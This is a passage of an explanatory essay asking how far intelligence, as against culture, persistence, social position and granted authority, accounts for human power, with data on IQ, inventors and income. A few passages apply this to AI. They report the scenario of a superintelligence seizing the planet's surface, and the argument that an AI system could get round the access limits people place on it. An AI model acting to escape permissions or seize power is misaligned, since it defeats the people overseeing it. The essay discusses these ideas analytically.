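A plot of creativity against IQ could show a fan, with low scorers all producing little and high scorers producing anything from nothing to a great deal. That would show that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, as Graham says. It wouldn't confirm the threshold hypothesis, because the multiplying rule also produces a fan and has no threshold. Suppose everything other than intelligence is worth between 0 and 2. Under the multiplying rule, people with an intelligence of 1 produce between 0 and 2, and people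 with an intelligence of 1.5 produce between 0 and 3. Under the threshold hypothesis, both groups would have the same range if both were above the threshold. The theories differ in whether average creativity keeps rising with intelligence above that point.

A second trap is range restriction. IQ varies less among people who score above 120, about one person in eleven, than in the whole population. The correlation between IQ and creativity will therefore be weaker among them even if each extra point helps exactly as much as it does lower down. Researchers instead have to compare how much creativity rises per IQ point on each side of the supposed threshold. They disagree about whether that rate changes, partly because they measure creativity in different ways. In one common test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, which is very different from developing a theory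 of gravity.

In the Swedish data, extra points of cognitive ability were worth more in wages at the top of the ability range than at the bottom, which is the opposite of a threshold effect. Wages are a poor measure of creativity, but the result counts against any general rule that intelligence stops mattering once a person has enough of it.

Creativity and persistence can also interfere with each other. Credé suggested that persistence helps when a task is well defined and just takes a long time, or when the early stages of learning are hard, as with a musical instrument. On creative tasks, he thought, it can mean repeating a method that does not work. His example was Einstein, who struggled for years with the equations of general relativity until he turned to better mathematicians, among them his friend Marcel Grossmann. Einstein was persistent throughout, but it was changing his approach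 that helped. The simple multiplying rule cannot account for this, because it treats more of any trait as always better.

### Ambition

Ambition means wanting large or far-reaching outcomes, as distinct from being able to get them. Galton's "zeal" is a similar idea. *Developmental Antecedents of Achieved Eminence* (Simonton, 1987), a review of research on famous people, covers motivation separately from intellectual development, schooling, mentors and the spirit of the age.

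To find out what ambition contributes, researchers have to ask people about their aims while they are young and follow them for decades. Asking only successful people afterwards would miss those who aimed just as high and failed. Researchers also have to separate aims from abilities. A pupil with excellent marks is more likely to aim for a university place, so high aims may predict success partly because they reflect marks that would have brought success anyway.

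The West Point and Swedish studies both started early, but neither isolates ambition. Everyone at West Point had already chosen to try to become an army officer, so the study leaves out most people who didn't want to be one. The Swedish psychologists rated how well a man would cope, not how ambitious he was. Edin and colleagues found that non-cognitive skill became more important for promotion to leadership positions, but promotion depends both on who wants the post and on whom the employer picks. A highly rated man who never applied would look the same in the records as one whose employer passed him over.

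In the multiplying model, ambition would increase the effect of the other traits. The imaginary mathematician with the highest scores and no influence may not want influence, and improving her reasoning would not change that.

### How far these traits belong to intelligence

Yudkowsky replies that persistence, social skill and enthusiasm are also products of the brain. Lindqvist and Vestman largely agree. They write that most or all of the traits they call non-cognitive involve some form of cognition, and they use the term only for abilities distinct from solving abstract problems. Graham likewise does not think creativity can be separated from intelligence, and says he would be reluctant to call anyone smart who lacked independence of mind.

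A stronger form of the reply is that these traits correlate with test scores, so studies of persistence are partly studies of intelligence. Persistence also raises test scores, since a person who keeps trying on the hard questions will do better on an intelligence test. However, grit still predicted grades at West Point among cadets with equal exam scores, and it predicted income in Germany among people with equal cognitive ability and education. The correlation between grit and exam scores among Wetzler's cadets was −0.09, so grit there cannot have been a proxy for test scores. The effects that remain after these controls are modest, but they are not effects of intelligence, at least if intelligence means what tests measure.

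If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, it includes persistence and creativity, but ambition fits less easily. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, wanting to run a country would not in itself raise a person's score. Lindqvist and Vestman note a related view among economists, that persistence and dependability may be better described as preferences than as skills. A worker who keeps at a dull task may be no more capable than a colleague who stops, and may just mind the task less.

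## Shared culture as the source of human power

Some researchers think human power comes mostly from cumulative culture rather than from individual traits such as ability, persistence and ambition. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The best-known defenders of this view are the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they accept that humans are probably smarter than other animals, but argue that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to learn alone everything needed to live in even one habitat.

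Boyd and colleagues start from how widely humans live. People left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago they occupied nearly every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands. Genetic change played only a small part. Greater intelligence does not bring other animals a similar spread. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far ahead of opossums, but none of them lives in nearly as many habitats as humans. Boyd and colleagues see a sharp break between humans and other animals only in learning from others. Chimpanzees have local traditions and sometimes teach, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence so far that their tools have built up over generations beyond three parts. A defender of general intelligence could answer that its benefits may appear only above some level that no other animal has reached.

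### Starving where others lived well

On King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. They ambushed seals at breathing holes in the ice. They had no good wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler and lashed a web of sinew to the back for strength.

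In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the crew eventually tried to escape on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture*, a guest post for the Leakey Foundation, that Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The Inuit name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, where he sought out the local Netsilik people and learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

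Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, and they had two years and every reason to work out how to survive. But the two groups differed in more than culture. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and more than a hundred of them had to find food in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Amundsen had only a handful of men to feed. Scholars also choose which expeditions to describe, so a count that included the ones that coped would be stronger evidence.

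The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test because they were living in their own territory. In the 1820s an epidemic killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but did not know how to make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few fish, though the local streams were full of them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

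### Why copying is more than a short cut

Copying a good tool takes less effort than inventing one, but Boyd and colleagues show that this alone does not explain why a species that copies does well. Suppose a good tool is worth 1 and working out the design takes effort equal to 0.2, so people who think for themselves end up with 0.8. A lone imitator copies one of them and ends up with 1, so imitators multiply. But conditions change, and as imitators spread, they increasingly copy each other and more often get designs that suited an earlier time or another place. The value of copying falls until it too is 0.8, leaving everyone exactly as well off as if nobody had ever imitated.

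Copying therefore helps a population only if it also leads to better tools. Copying can do this when people work things out for themselves where the evidence is clear and copy where it is not. It also lets each generation start from a decent bow rather than from scratch. About half of small random changes to a decent design improve it, while large changes nearly always make it worse. People can also copy whoever's bow shoots farthest without knowing which features make the difference.

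The keel of the West Greenland kayak emerged without anyone setting out to design it. Hunters could not aim a gun from a kayak because it veered off course when they put down the paddle. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to his stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made even cruder versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position, the plates kept the kayak steady enough for shooting. Over the next fifty years, small improvements turned them into the modern keel.

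Thinking for oneself sometimes does harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious illness over the years. A clever cook who stopped halfway because the food already tasted fine would slowly poison the family. Experiments with puzzle boxes suggest that children are prepared for this kind of problem. They copy every step an adult performs, including steps that look pointless, while chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and open the box more efficiently. Copying everything can also spread useless or harmful customs.

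### The cognitive niche

*The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) gives reasoning a much larger role. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, builds on an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Nearly everything that animals eat has evolved defences, such as speed or armour in prey and poisons in plants, and the animals that eat them slowly evolve ways around these defences. Humans can invent a trap or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, while prey and plants can respond only over many generations. Pinker adds that prehistoric humans seem to have wiped out large animals whenever they entered a new region, so humans were formidable long before cities or writing.

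Pinker gives the example of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects, light a smoky fire at the entrance, and close the other exits when smoke rises from them. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened at the ground for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first try. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this skill and improvised the rest.

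Pinker also considers sharing important. Someone who teaches another person to fish still knows how, whereas someone who gives away a fish no longer has it. People can therefore give others valuable knowledge at little loss to themselves, which makes cooperation worthwhile, and language makes sharing knowledge even easier. In his account, reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more useful. He thinks it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the human mind evolved. That is a somewhat different question from how people came to live in the Arctic, so the two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest.

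Another, simpler reply to Boyd and colleagues is that learning from others is itself a mental ability. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, lists cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence, along with abstract thought, causal reasoning and language. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports a brain-imaging study in which the network that people use to reason about tools was also active when they watched others make tools or teach toolmaking. If copying a bow well takes some understanding of bows, learning from others and reasoning about tools may be hard to separate. But however good Franklin's crew were at learning, they had almost none of the local knowledge they needed, and they failed to get it from the people who had it.

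### What would separate the two accounts

Pinker proposes a genetic test. If he is right, many genes that affect intelligence, language or social life should show signs of natural selection in the human line. Such signs would be evidence against the view that culture explains everything. But Boyd and colleagues would expect much the same result, because they think a growing store of useful knowledge favoured larger brains that could absorb it.

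The accounts differ more clearly over what people understand. If inventions come from reasoning, somebody should know why a tool works and pass on the explanation with it, whereas copying and small changes can produce an excellent tool that none of its users can explain. Women in Fiji share taboos against eating certain fish during pregnancy. The taboos protect them from fish poisoning, but the women give quite different reasons for them. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes research by Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood on how well Hadza hunters in Tanzania understand their bows. The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs and missed others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. Harris and his colleagues found no sign that knowledge grew with age or that a few experts understood much more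 than the rest.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the same idea in a laboratory study published in 2019. French students adjusted weights on the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a one-metre track. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two designs and the speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Scores on a ten-question test of why some wheels are faster barely changed, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

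In 14 more chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Students who inherited a theory about only one factor, such as how close the weights should be to the axle, understood that factor better and the other factor less well, probably because they explored fewer designs.

A team in Lyon, which had argued that technical reasoning drives this kind of progress, noticed that every question in the test offered a third answer, "no difference", that was always wrong. Guessing among all three answers would give an average of 3.3 out of 10, and guessing between the two wheels would give 5, so scores near 4.5 are hard to interpret. The team rebuilt the wheel, removed the third answer and repeated the experiment in 2020. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one team member's account, explains that this time understanding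 rose along with speed. That removes the best evidence that understanding stays flat, but it does not show that understanding produced the faster wheels, since students may have learned from the better designs they inherited. Derex and Boyd had claimed only that technology can improve without reasoning, not that reasoning plays no part.

Another test is to compare young children with apes. If humans have more mental power of every kind, children should beat apes at everything, but if the human speciality is learning from others, they should lead mainly in social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. The table gives the share of trials each group got right, with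 a selection of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward that moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Following a reward when its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Comparing quantities after adding to them | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
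| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding a hint about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did no better than the apes overall on the physical tasks, but they did better on five of the six social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the "general intelligence hypothesis", by which they mean that humans perform every mental operation more efficiently than apes. This is narrower than a capacity to learn in many domains. A child of two and a half may already have the capacity that will later let them learn algebra and sailing, without showing it on tests of hidden rewards.

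The children's lead on the social tasks also depends heavily on learning from a demonstration, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without that task, the gap between children and chimpanzees in the social scores would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children did better than the apes at three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human speciality may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Pinker's view better. Another possible objection is that humans ran all the tests. The researchers answer that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with humans or with their own kind. They add that the apes were bolder than the children in the test rooms.

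None of this evidence shows people inventing complex technology by reasoning alone, or building it up with no understanding at all. It does favour Boyd and colleagues' view that a single mind cut off from other people's knowledge achieves very little, which matters for AI.

### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace makes this point with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in 21st-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not from his own. Bob also has better ways of working with others, such as banks and instant messages, while Alice had perhaps an occasional gathering of several tribes.

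Grace infers that an AI system as smart as a person would, on its own, achieve about as much as Alice, and that being somewhat smarter would not give it better technology than everyone else has. People buy what their whole society has invented, so someone twice as clever as anyone else can afford more of it but can't buy technology that doesn't exist yet. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She thinks that someone who expects a slightly superhuman system to design better weapons alone is confusing what one human can do with what a human society can do.

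She makes an exception for work that depends on the best single mind. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability does not help, so the first system to solve a 10 is better than all of humanity at that task, even though it is only a little better than the best human. How far her argument applies depends on whether a goal needs one hard idea or a lot of work.

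Alice and Bob live in different centuries, so comparing them cannot show how much intelligence matters among people who inherit the same knowledge. Grace argues that it matters little there too, because geniuses today live much like everyone else. Lindqvist and Vestman's wage figures for Swedish men also suggest a modest effect. But comfort and wages are poor measures of influence, since a scientist on an ordinary salary can change what millions of people are able to do.

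### Test scores and nations

If people benefit mainly from what others around them know, the average ability of a society might matter more to them than their own. The economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average test score has a far larger effect on its prosperity than a person's score has on that person's income, because people with higher scores tend to save more and cooperate better, which raises the incomes of those around them. A worker with average scores would then be better off in a high-scoring country than a high scorer would be in a low-scoring one.

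The national figures are weak evidence for an effect of that size. The best-known table of national IQs, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, relied on small or unrepresentative samples for some countries and on guesses based on neighbouring countries for many others. Prosperity also raises test scores, through better food and more schooling. Klotz notes that economic development is correlated with investment in education, research and people's cognitive skills, but that correlation would appear whether skills increased wealth or wealth increased skills. Averaging across a country also largely cancels out the luck that makes one person rich and another poor, so scores and income would be more closely correlated among nations than among people even if an extra point raised income by the same amount for both. Jones's mechanism is plausible and resembles the one Boyd and colleagues propose, but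 comparisons between countries cannot show how strong it is.

### Copies that share what they learn

If human power comes from a society of minds with a common store of knowledge, AI systems might form such a society too, and share knowledge more effectively than people do. Training a human expert takes decades, and the next expert starts again from childhood. A company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies, each with all its skills. Pinker's teacher keeps the skill of fishing but needs time to pass it on, while copying a program passes on every skill at once. Developers can also train later versions on what many copies have learned. As long as one copy survived, the knowledge could not be lost in an epidemic, as it was among the Polar Inuit.

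Grace accepts part of this. She guesses that AI systems will easily be better than humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. If so, she says, people's misunderstanding of where human power comes from may make little difference to the outcome. She also allows that a set of AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people. But she doubts that AI systems will get everything humanity knows, because people also learn by copying habits, and a factory contains knowledge that its owner may never have seen written down. AI systems may also lack the rights and permissions that let people use what their society knows.

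The model of imitators suggests another limit. A thousand copies that only shared what they already knew would add no new knowledge, and identical copies might all try the same things and make the same mistakes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* covers laboratory studies that found improvements accumulate more readily with teaching or language, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. Sharing everything with everyone at once may therefore not be best. But whoever runs the copies can give them different instructions, decide which groups exchange results, and change the arrangement whenever another works better.

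## Social position, trust and resources

People with access to the same knowledge can still differ greatly in power. A president and a bus driver can read the same books and buy the same phone, but only the president can order an air strike. Some writers attribute such differences mainly to what other people grant someone, especially authority, money and trust.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes how a conversation about definitions led him to separate the two. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin would count as the most intelligent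 person who ever lived. He could use a narrower definition, such as skill at handling abstract concepts, but he observes that "the physicists are not running the world," so the most powerful people are not those with the most of that skill.

A defender of the broad definition can escape the first half of the dilemma by insisting that intelligence be measured across "a wide range of domains." Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments where nobody has heard of the agent or obeys it, and Stalin's signature would have no effect there. But if intelligence includes only the abilities Stalin would have kept without his office, it no longer explains how much he could do with that office.

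The second half rests on less evidence than it seems to. Patel guesses that extreme power may be even less correlated with abstract ability than with height, but he gives no figures. The most powerful people would not be the cleverest even if the correlation were fairly strong. Suppose power followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.5 with IQ. Someone at a one-in-a-million level of power would be 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, but the best guess for their IQ would be only about 2.4 standard deviations above average, or 136. Nearly one person in a hundred would score higher than that, including many physicists.

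Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers removed everything except strategic reasoning. He says Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. The handover between presidents supports this view, since the outgoing president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day without becoming any less intelligent.

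### Richard Trevithick's grave

Patel's example of ability without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick in the 18th and 19th centuries helped Britain build a global empire. So inventive ability may have made Britain powerful even though it gave Trevithick little power himself.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", roughly the ability to do things, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise would not. Trevithick greatly increased his country's power to move heavy loads but gained hardly any power over other people.

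Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, lists three ways to exercise power over people: directly making their lives better or worse, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. A minister who grants licences can do the first two simply by holding the post. Someone without a post has to rely largely on the third, where skill at persuasion should matter most. Lazar adds that social structures, meaning networks of roles, rules and expectations, often determine who has power over whom, though he holds that only people or other agents exercise it.

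A president's power would vanish if everyone stopped recognising the office, but human power over gorillas does not depend on recognition, because gorillas never recognised human authority. Authority that people grant each other helps to explain why one human outranks another, and it helps large numbers of humans to act together, but humans needed some other advantage to dominate animals.

### Holding a key and picking a lock

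*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post on LessWrong, likens granted power to a key. A rich man controls resources because banks and companies respond to his passwords, signature and identity documents. These belong to him, but they are useful only because other people have built a world that responds to them. The post compares this "keyholder" power to the power of a promised king in a fantasy novel, who rules because he inherited the right ancient object. Knowing a password is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't require cleverness, and being clever doesn't help much in guessing one.

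A wizard in the same novel is powerful because he understands how the world works and can exploit it, and the post likens him to a hacker. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that a system's owners did not intend a user to have, as when someone with an ordinary account finds a flaw that gives them administrator access. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* proposes that intelligence shows itself as this ability to get more access than one was given.

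By this test, a minister who redirects billions with a signature has only used the authority of the office. A clerk who finds a way to move the money without that authority must have understood something about how the department works.

Keys are also much easier to acquire for someone who already has some. The post suggests that, as a first approximation, the rate at which someone's power grows depends on how much they already have, as with money invested at a fixed rate of return. If an ordinary investor starts with £1 million and earns 5% a year, a brilliant one who starts with £10,000 and earns 10% would take about 99 years to catch up, so over a career the head start matters far more than the talent.

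The post does predict that a large enough lead in intelligence would allow sudden jumps in power, as when a superintelligence invents new manufacturing technology and seizes the planet's surface. It expresses less confidence that any individual has ever made such a jump. It identifies no clear case since people began allocating resources by rank and ownership, and suggests that such jumps may get harder as people restrict access to more of the world's resources. It raises the possibility that world leaders underestimate a superintelligence because they have spent their careers where those restrictions hold, and that the post's own readers, many of them self-taught outsiders, overestimate one.

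### How often the more intelligent side wins

Grace doubts that intelligence reliably overcomes other advantages. If it did, the more intelligent side would tend to end up in control wherever two sides met. She says that money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination also help people gain power, and that she knows of no reason why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these.

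Her evidence is a set of quick comparisons. Elephants do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest gain for a lead of two standard deviations. Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that writers, actors and comedians often become rich and famous by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, do so less often. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should bring at least as much wealth and fame as displaying it.

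Some of these comparisons are weak. Elephants and gnats rarely want the same things, so they rarely compete. Mensa is a club, and nothing suggests that its members share an aim that requires power. Grace herself allows that the entertainers' success may only reflect fields in which a few winners take nearly everything, and there are many poor comedians for each famous one. Several of the world's largest fortunes also belong to people who began as programmers.

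Malaria is a better test than gnats because humans and mosquitoes are in conflict over it. Humans are far more intelligent and have fought the disease for more than a century, yet it still kills several hundred thousand people a year. Mosquitoes and parasites have the advantage of large numbers and fast breeding. But humans have eliminated malaria from Europe and the United States, so intelligence was enough to defeat it where people also had money and working governments.

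Grace separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have a still larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share later, even from a worse start. The two investors show how both can be true. The rich one's lead in pounds grows for decades, but the brilliant one eventually overtakes if the difference in returns lasts long enough. Checking the claim that intelligence eventually wins therefore requires a time limit, and defending it requires an argument that nobody will change the rules or take the money in the meantime.

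Unlike money, trust can fall when someone is too cunning. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a similar point about voters, who may find it easier to check that a leader sticks to known principles than to check the aims of a brilliant schemer. If so, people who hand out power sometimes deliberately pass over the most capable candidate. Neither source offers data on how often this happens.

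In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply the distinction between capability and power to AI. They attribute human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence, and argue that power is what matters for judging AI's effects. For example, a bank's program that spots every fraud but only sends a list to a clerk has great capability and little power. If the bank lets it freeze accounts, its power increases sharply while its capability stays the same.

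On this view, people can limit what AI does by deciding what it can access, however capable it becomes. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. An opponent would object that granting a system few permissions limits its power only if it cannot get more by itself, and that finding a way round permissions is itself a capability.

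### Who becomes an inventor

There is unusually good evidence on how people's starting position affects whether they become inventors. Invention is also a demanding test of the view that position matters, because a patent, unlike a seat in parliament, depends on solving a problem rather than winning votes. If family background makes a large difference even here, it probably matters at least as much for posts that other people decide who gets.

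In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked American patent and tax records to trace inventors back to their parents' incomes. Among children born between 1980 and 1984, about 8 in 1,000 from the richest 1% of families had applied for or received a patent by 2014, ten times the rate for children from families with below-median incomes.

Richer children might become inventors more often because they are better at the relevant subjects. To check, Bell and colleagues used the maths scores of about 430,000 children from New York City's public schools. In this group, 1.93 of every 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, against 0.52 of every 1,000 of the rest. The researchers calculated that the lower rate would have been 0.96 if the poorer children had had the same spread of scores in third grade, at about age eight, as the richer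 ones. Test scores therefore accounted for 0.44 of the gap of 1.41, or 31%.

This 31% is a share of the gap between two groups, not the share of variance explained. A test could account for the whole gap between rich and poor children and still be nearly useless for predicting which children will become inventors, because more than 99% of each group never do. Only 452 of these New York children had become inventors.

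Scores and family income also seemed to interact. Among children from richer families, those near the top of the maths tests were much more likely to become inventors than those with lower scores, but high scores made far less difference for other children. Within the top 5% of scorers, the richer children were more than twice as likely as the others to become inventors. This pattern is what the model in which traits multiply would predict if family position is one more factor.

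By eighth grade, at about 13, maths scores accounted for 48% of the gap. Bell and colleagues suspect that poorer children start out with similar ability and fall behind as they grow up. They estimate that scores would account for only 5.7% of the gap at birth, but this figure deserves little weight because it comes from extending a straight line back from six years of school tests. They also suggest that the rise may occur simply because tests for older children measure inborn ability better. The scores could also overstate the role of inborn ability. Children from rich and poor families have already lived in different surroundings for eight years before the first test, so even the 31% may partly reflect those surroundings.

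Money alone is unlikely to be the missing part. The rate of invention rises by 22% between families with an income of about $193,000 and families with about $420,000, and few families earning $193,000 were probably too poor to support a promising child. Bell and colleagues think that knowing inventors matters more. Children of inventors were nine times as likely to invent as other children. Genes could explain that gap, but they are unlikely to make someone invent amplifiers rather than antennas, and the children of inventors tended to work in their father's field. Nearly 1 in 1,000 patented in the same narrow class of technology as their father, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most closely related class.

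Bell and colleagues also studied families that moved, and found that children were more likely to become inventors the earlier they arrived in an area with many inventors. They estimate that moving a child from a place like New Orleans to a place like Austin, Texas, would raise the chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. Growing up near female inventors, but not male ones, made girls more likely to become inventors. Third-grade maths scores accounted for only 2.4% of the gap between boys and girls in rates of becoming inventors.

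In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 had become inventors. Children of high-income parents were again about ten times as likely to invent as children of parents at the bottom of the income distribution, even though Finland's low inequality, high social mobility and free university education should weaken the link with family background.

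Most of that link with income disappeared once Aghion and colleagues took account of whether a parent had a master's degree. But educated parents may also differ from others in ways that a degree does not cause, so the researchers used the distance between the parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19. People born closer to a university were more likely to take a degree. If distance affects the next generation only through that degree, comparing the children of people born near to and far from a university shows the effect of the degree itself, which the researchers found to be large. The assumption is open to doubt, since university towns offer families other advantages, but the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of each municipality and made use of newly opened universities.

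A further check using the Finnish army's intelligence tests gave similar results for men, so the advantage of having an educated parent does not seem to come only from sons having higher scores. The advantage also depended on the schools. After Finland introduced comprehensive schooling in the early 1970s, replacing a system that sorted pupils into different tracks, parents' education made much less difference to who became an inventor.

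In both countries, a good starting position seems to help children mostly through what the people around them know and which careers those people lead them to consider. Boyd and colleagues would recognise this as learning from others. It also means that inventors' families are a poor guide to the value of wealth or office themselves, which may matter more in business and politics. Ability also matters. Maths scores at age eight predicted who would invent decades later, and a rich family did not make up for low scores.

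### Position won by skill

An obvious reply to Patel is that people often get their positions because they are good at winning them. Stalin, a cobbler's son, reached the top by outmanoeuvring his rivals. His office multiplied his power, but he had to win it first. A handover between presidents shows how much power the post adds, but not what it takes to win it.

Skill explains who holds a position better in some cases than in others. An heir needs no skill to inherit. Bell and colleagues report that children of the richest 1% are 27 times as likely as children from the poorer half to reach the top 1% of incomes. Gifts, schools, contacts and inherited ability all contribute to this gap, but the figure doesn't separate their effects. Test scores for politicians and chief executives are more direct evidence, and they show some selection for ability.

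One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The answer is almost certainly no, and that is a fair objection to the view that intelligence is irrelevant to power. But about 98% of people score above 70. Even if the true minimum were 120, some 23 million people in a country of 250 million adults would meet it, and only one of them could be president at a time. A strict requirement can therefore still leave the choice almost entirely to charisma, ambition, connections and luck. The same reader pointed out that intelligence can contribute strongly to extreme power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, which is consistent with Patel's observation about physicists.

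Others object that Patel defines intelligence too narrowly. Yudkowsky argued that charm and political judgment are also work that brains do, and *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* agrees that much of what people call charm is social intelligence. It adds that popular YouTubers are also in a mental contest with each other and with the site's algorithm. Patel accepts that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind, but he objects that making a system better at tasks such as coding does little to produce them.

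Authority and knowledge may also be more useful together. In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that Trump has authority but little sense of what it makes possible, because he does not know what physics and technology could do with that much human labour. A physicist may know what is possible but lack the authority to direct people. By that account, a country can combine the two only when the president listens to the physicist.

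## How well intelligence tests predict success

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that test scores have something to do with success. They disagree about how much of the difference between individuals the scores explain, and the amount varies greatly with the kind of success.

### Education, occupation and income

In 2007, the Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and he reprinted it in his thesis, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015). He included only studies that measured people's success at least three years after they took the test, which makes it less likely that a good job had raised their scores. He also left out groups such as university students or the staff of one company, whose members vary less than the general population, because this would weaken the correlations between scores and success.

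The table gives his correlations, with the variance explained in brackets. The test score figures come from the studies he thought most suitable, in which people took the test before age 19 and researchers recorded their success after age 29.

| Predictor | Education | Occupational status | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 0.56 (31%) | 0.45 (20%) | 0.23 (5%) |
| Index of parents' status | 0.55 (30%) | 0.38 (14%) | 0.18 (3%) |
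| Father's education | 0.50 (25%) | 0.31 (10%) | 0.17 (3%) |
| Father's occupation | 0.42 (18%) | 0.35 (12%) | 0.19 (4%) |
| Parents' income | 0.39 (15%) | 0.27 (7%) | 0.20 (4%) |
| School grades | 0.53 (28%) | 0.37 (14%) | 0.09 (1%) |

Test scores explain nearly a third of the variance in education but only about a twentieth of the variance in income. If scores, education and income all followed bell curves, about 69 of every 100 people with above-average scores would have above-average education, and about 57 would have above-average incomes. Both figures would be 50 if scores were unrelated to these outcomes.

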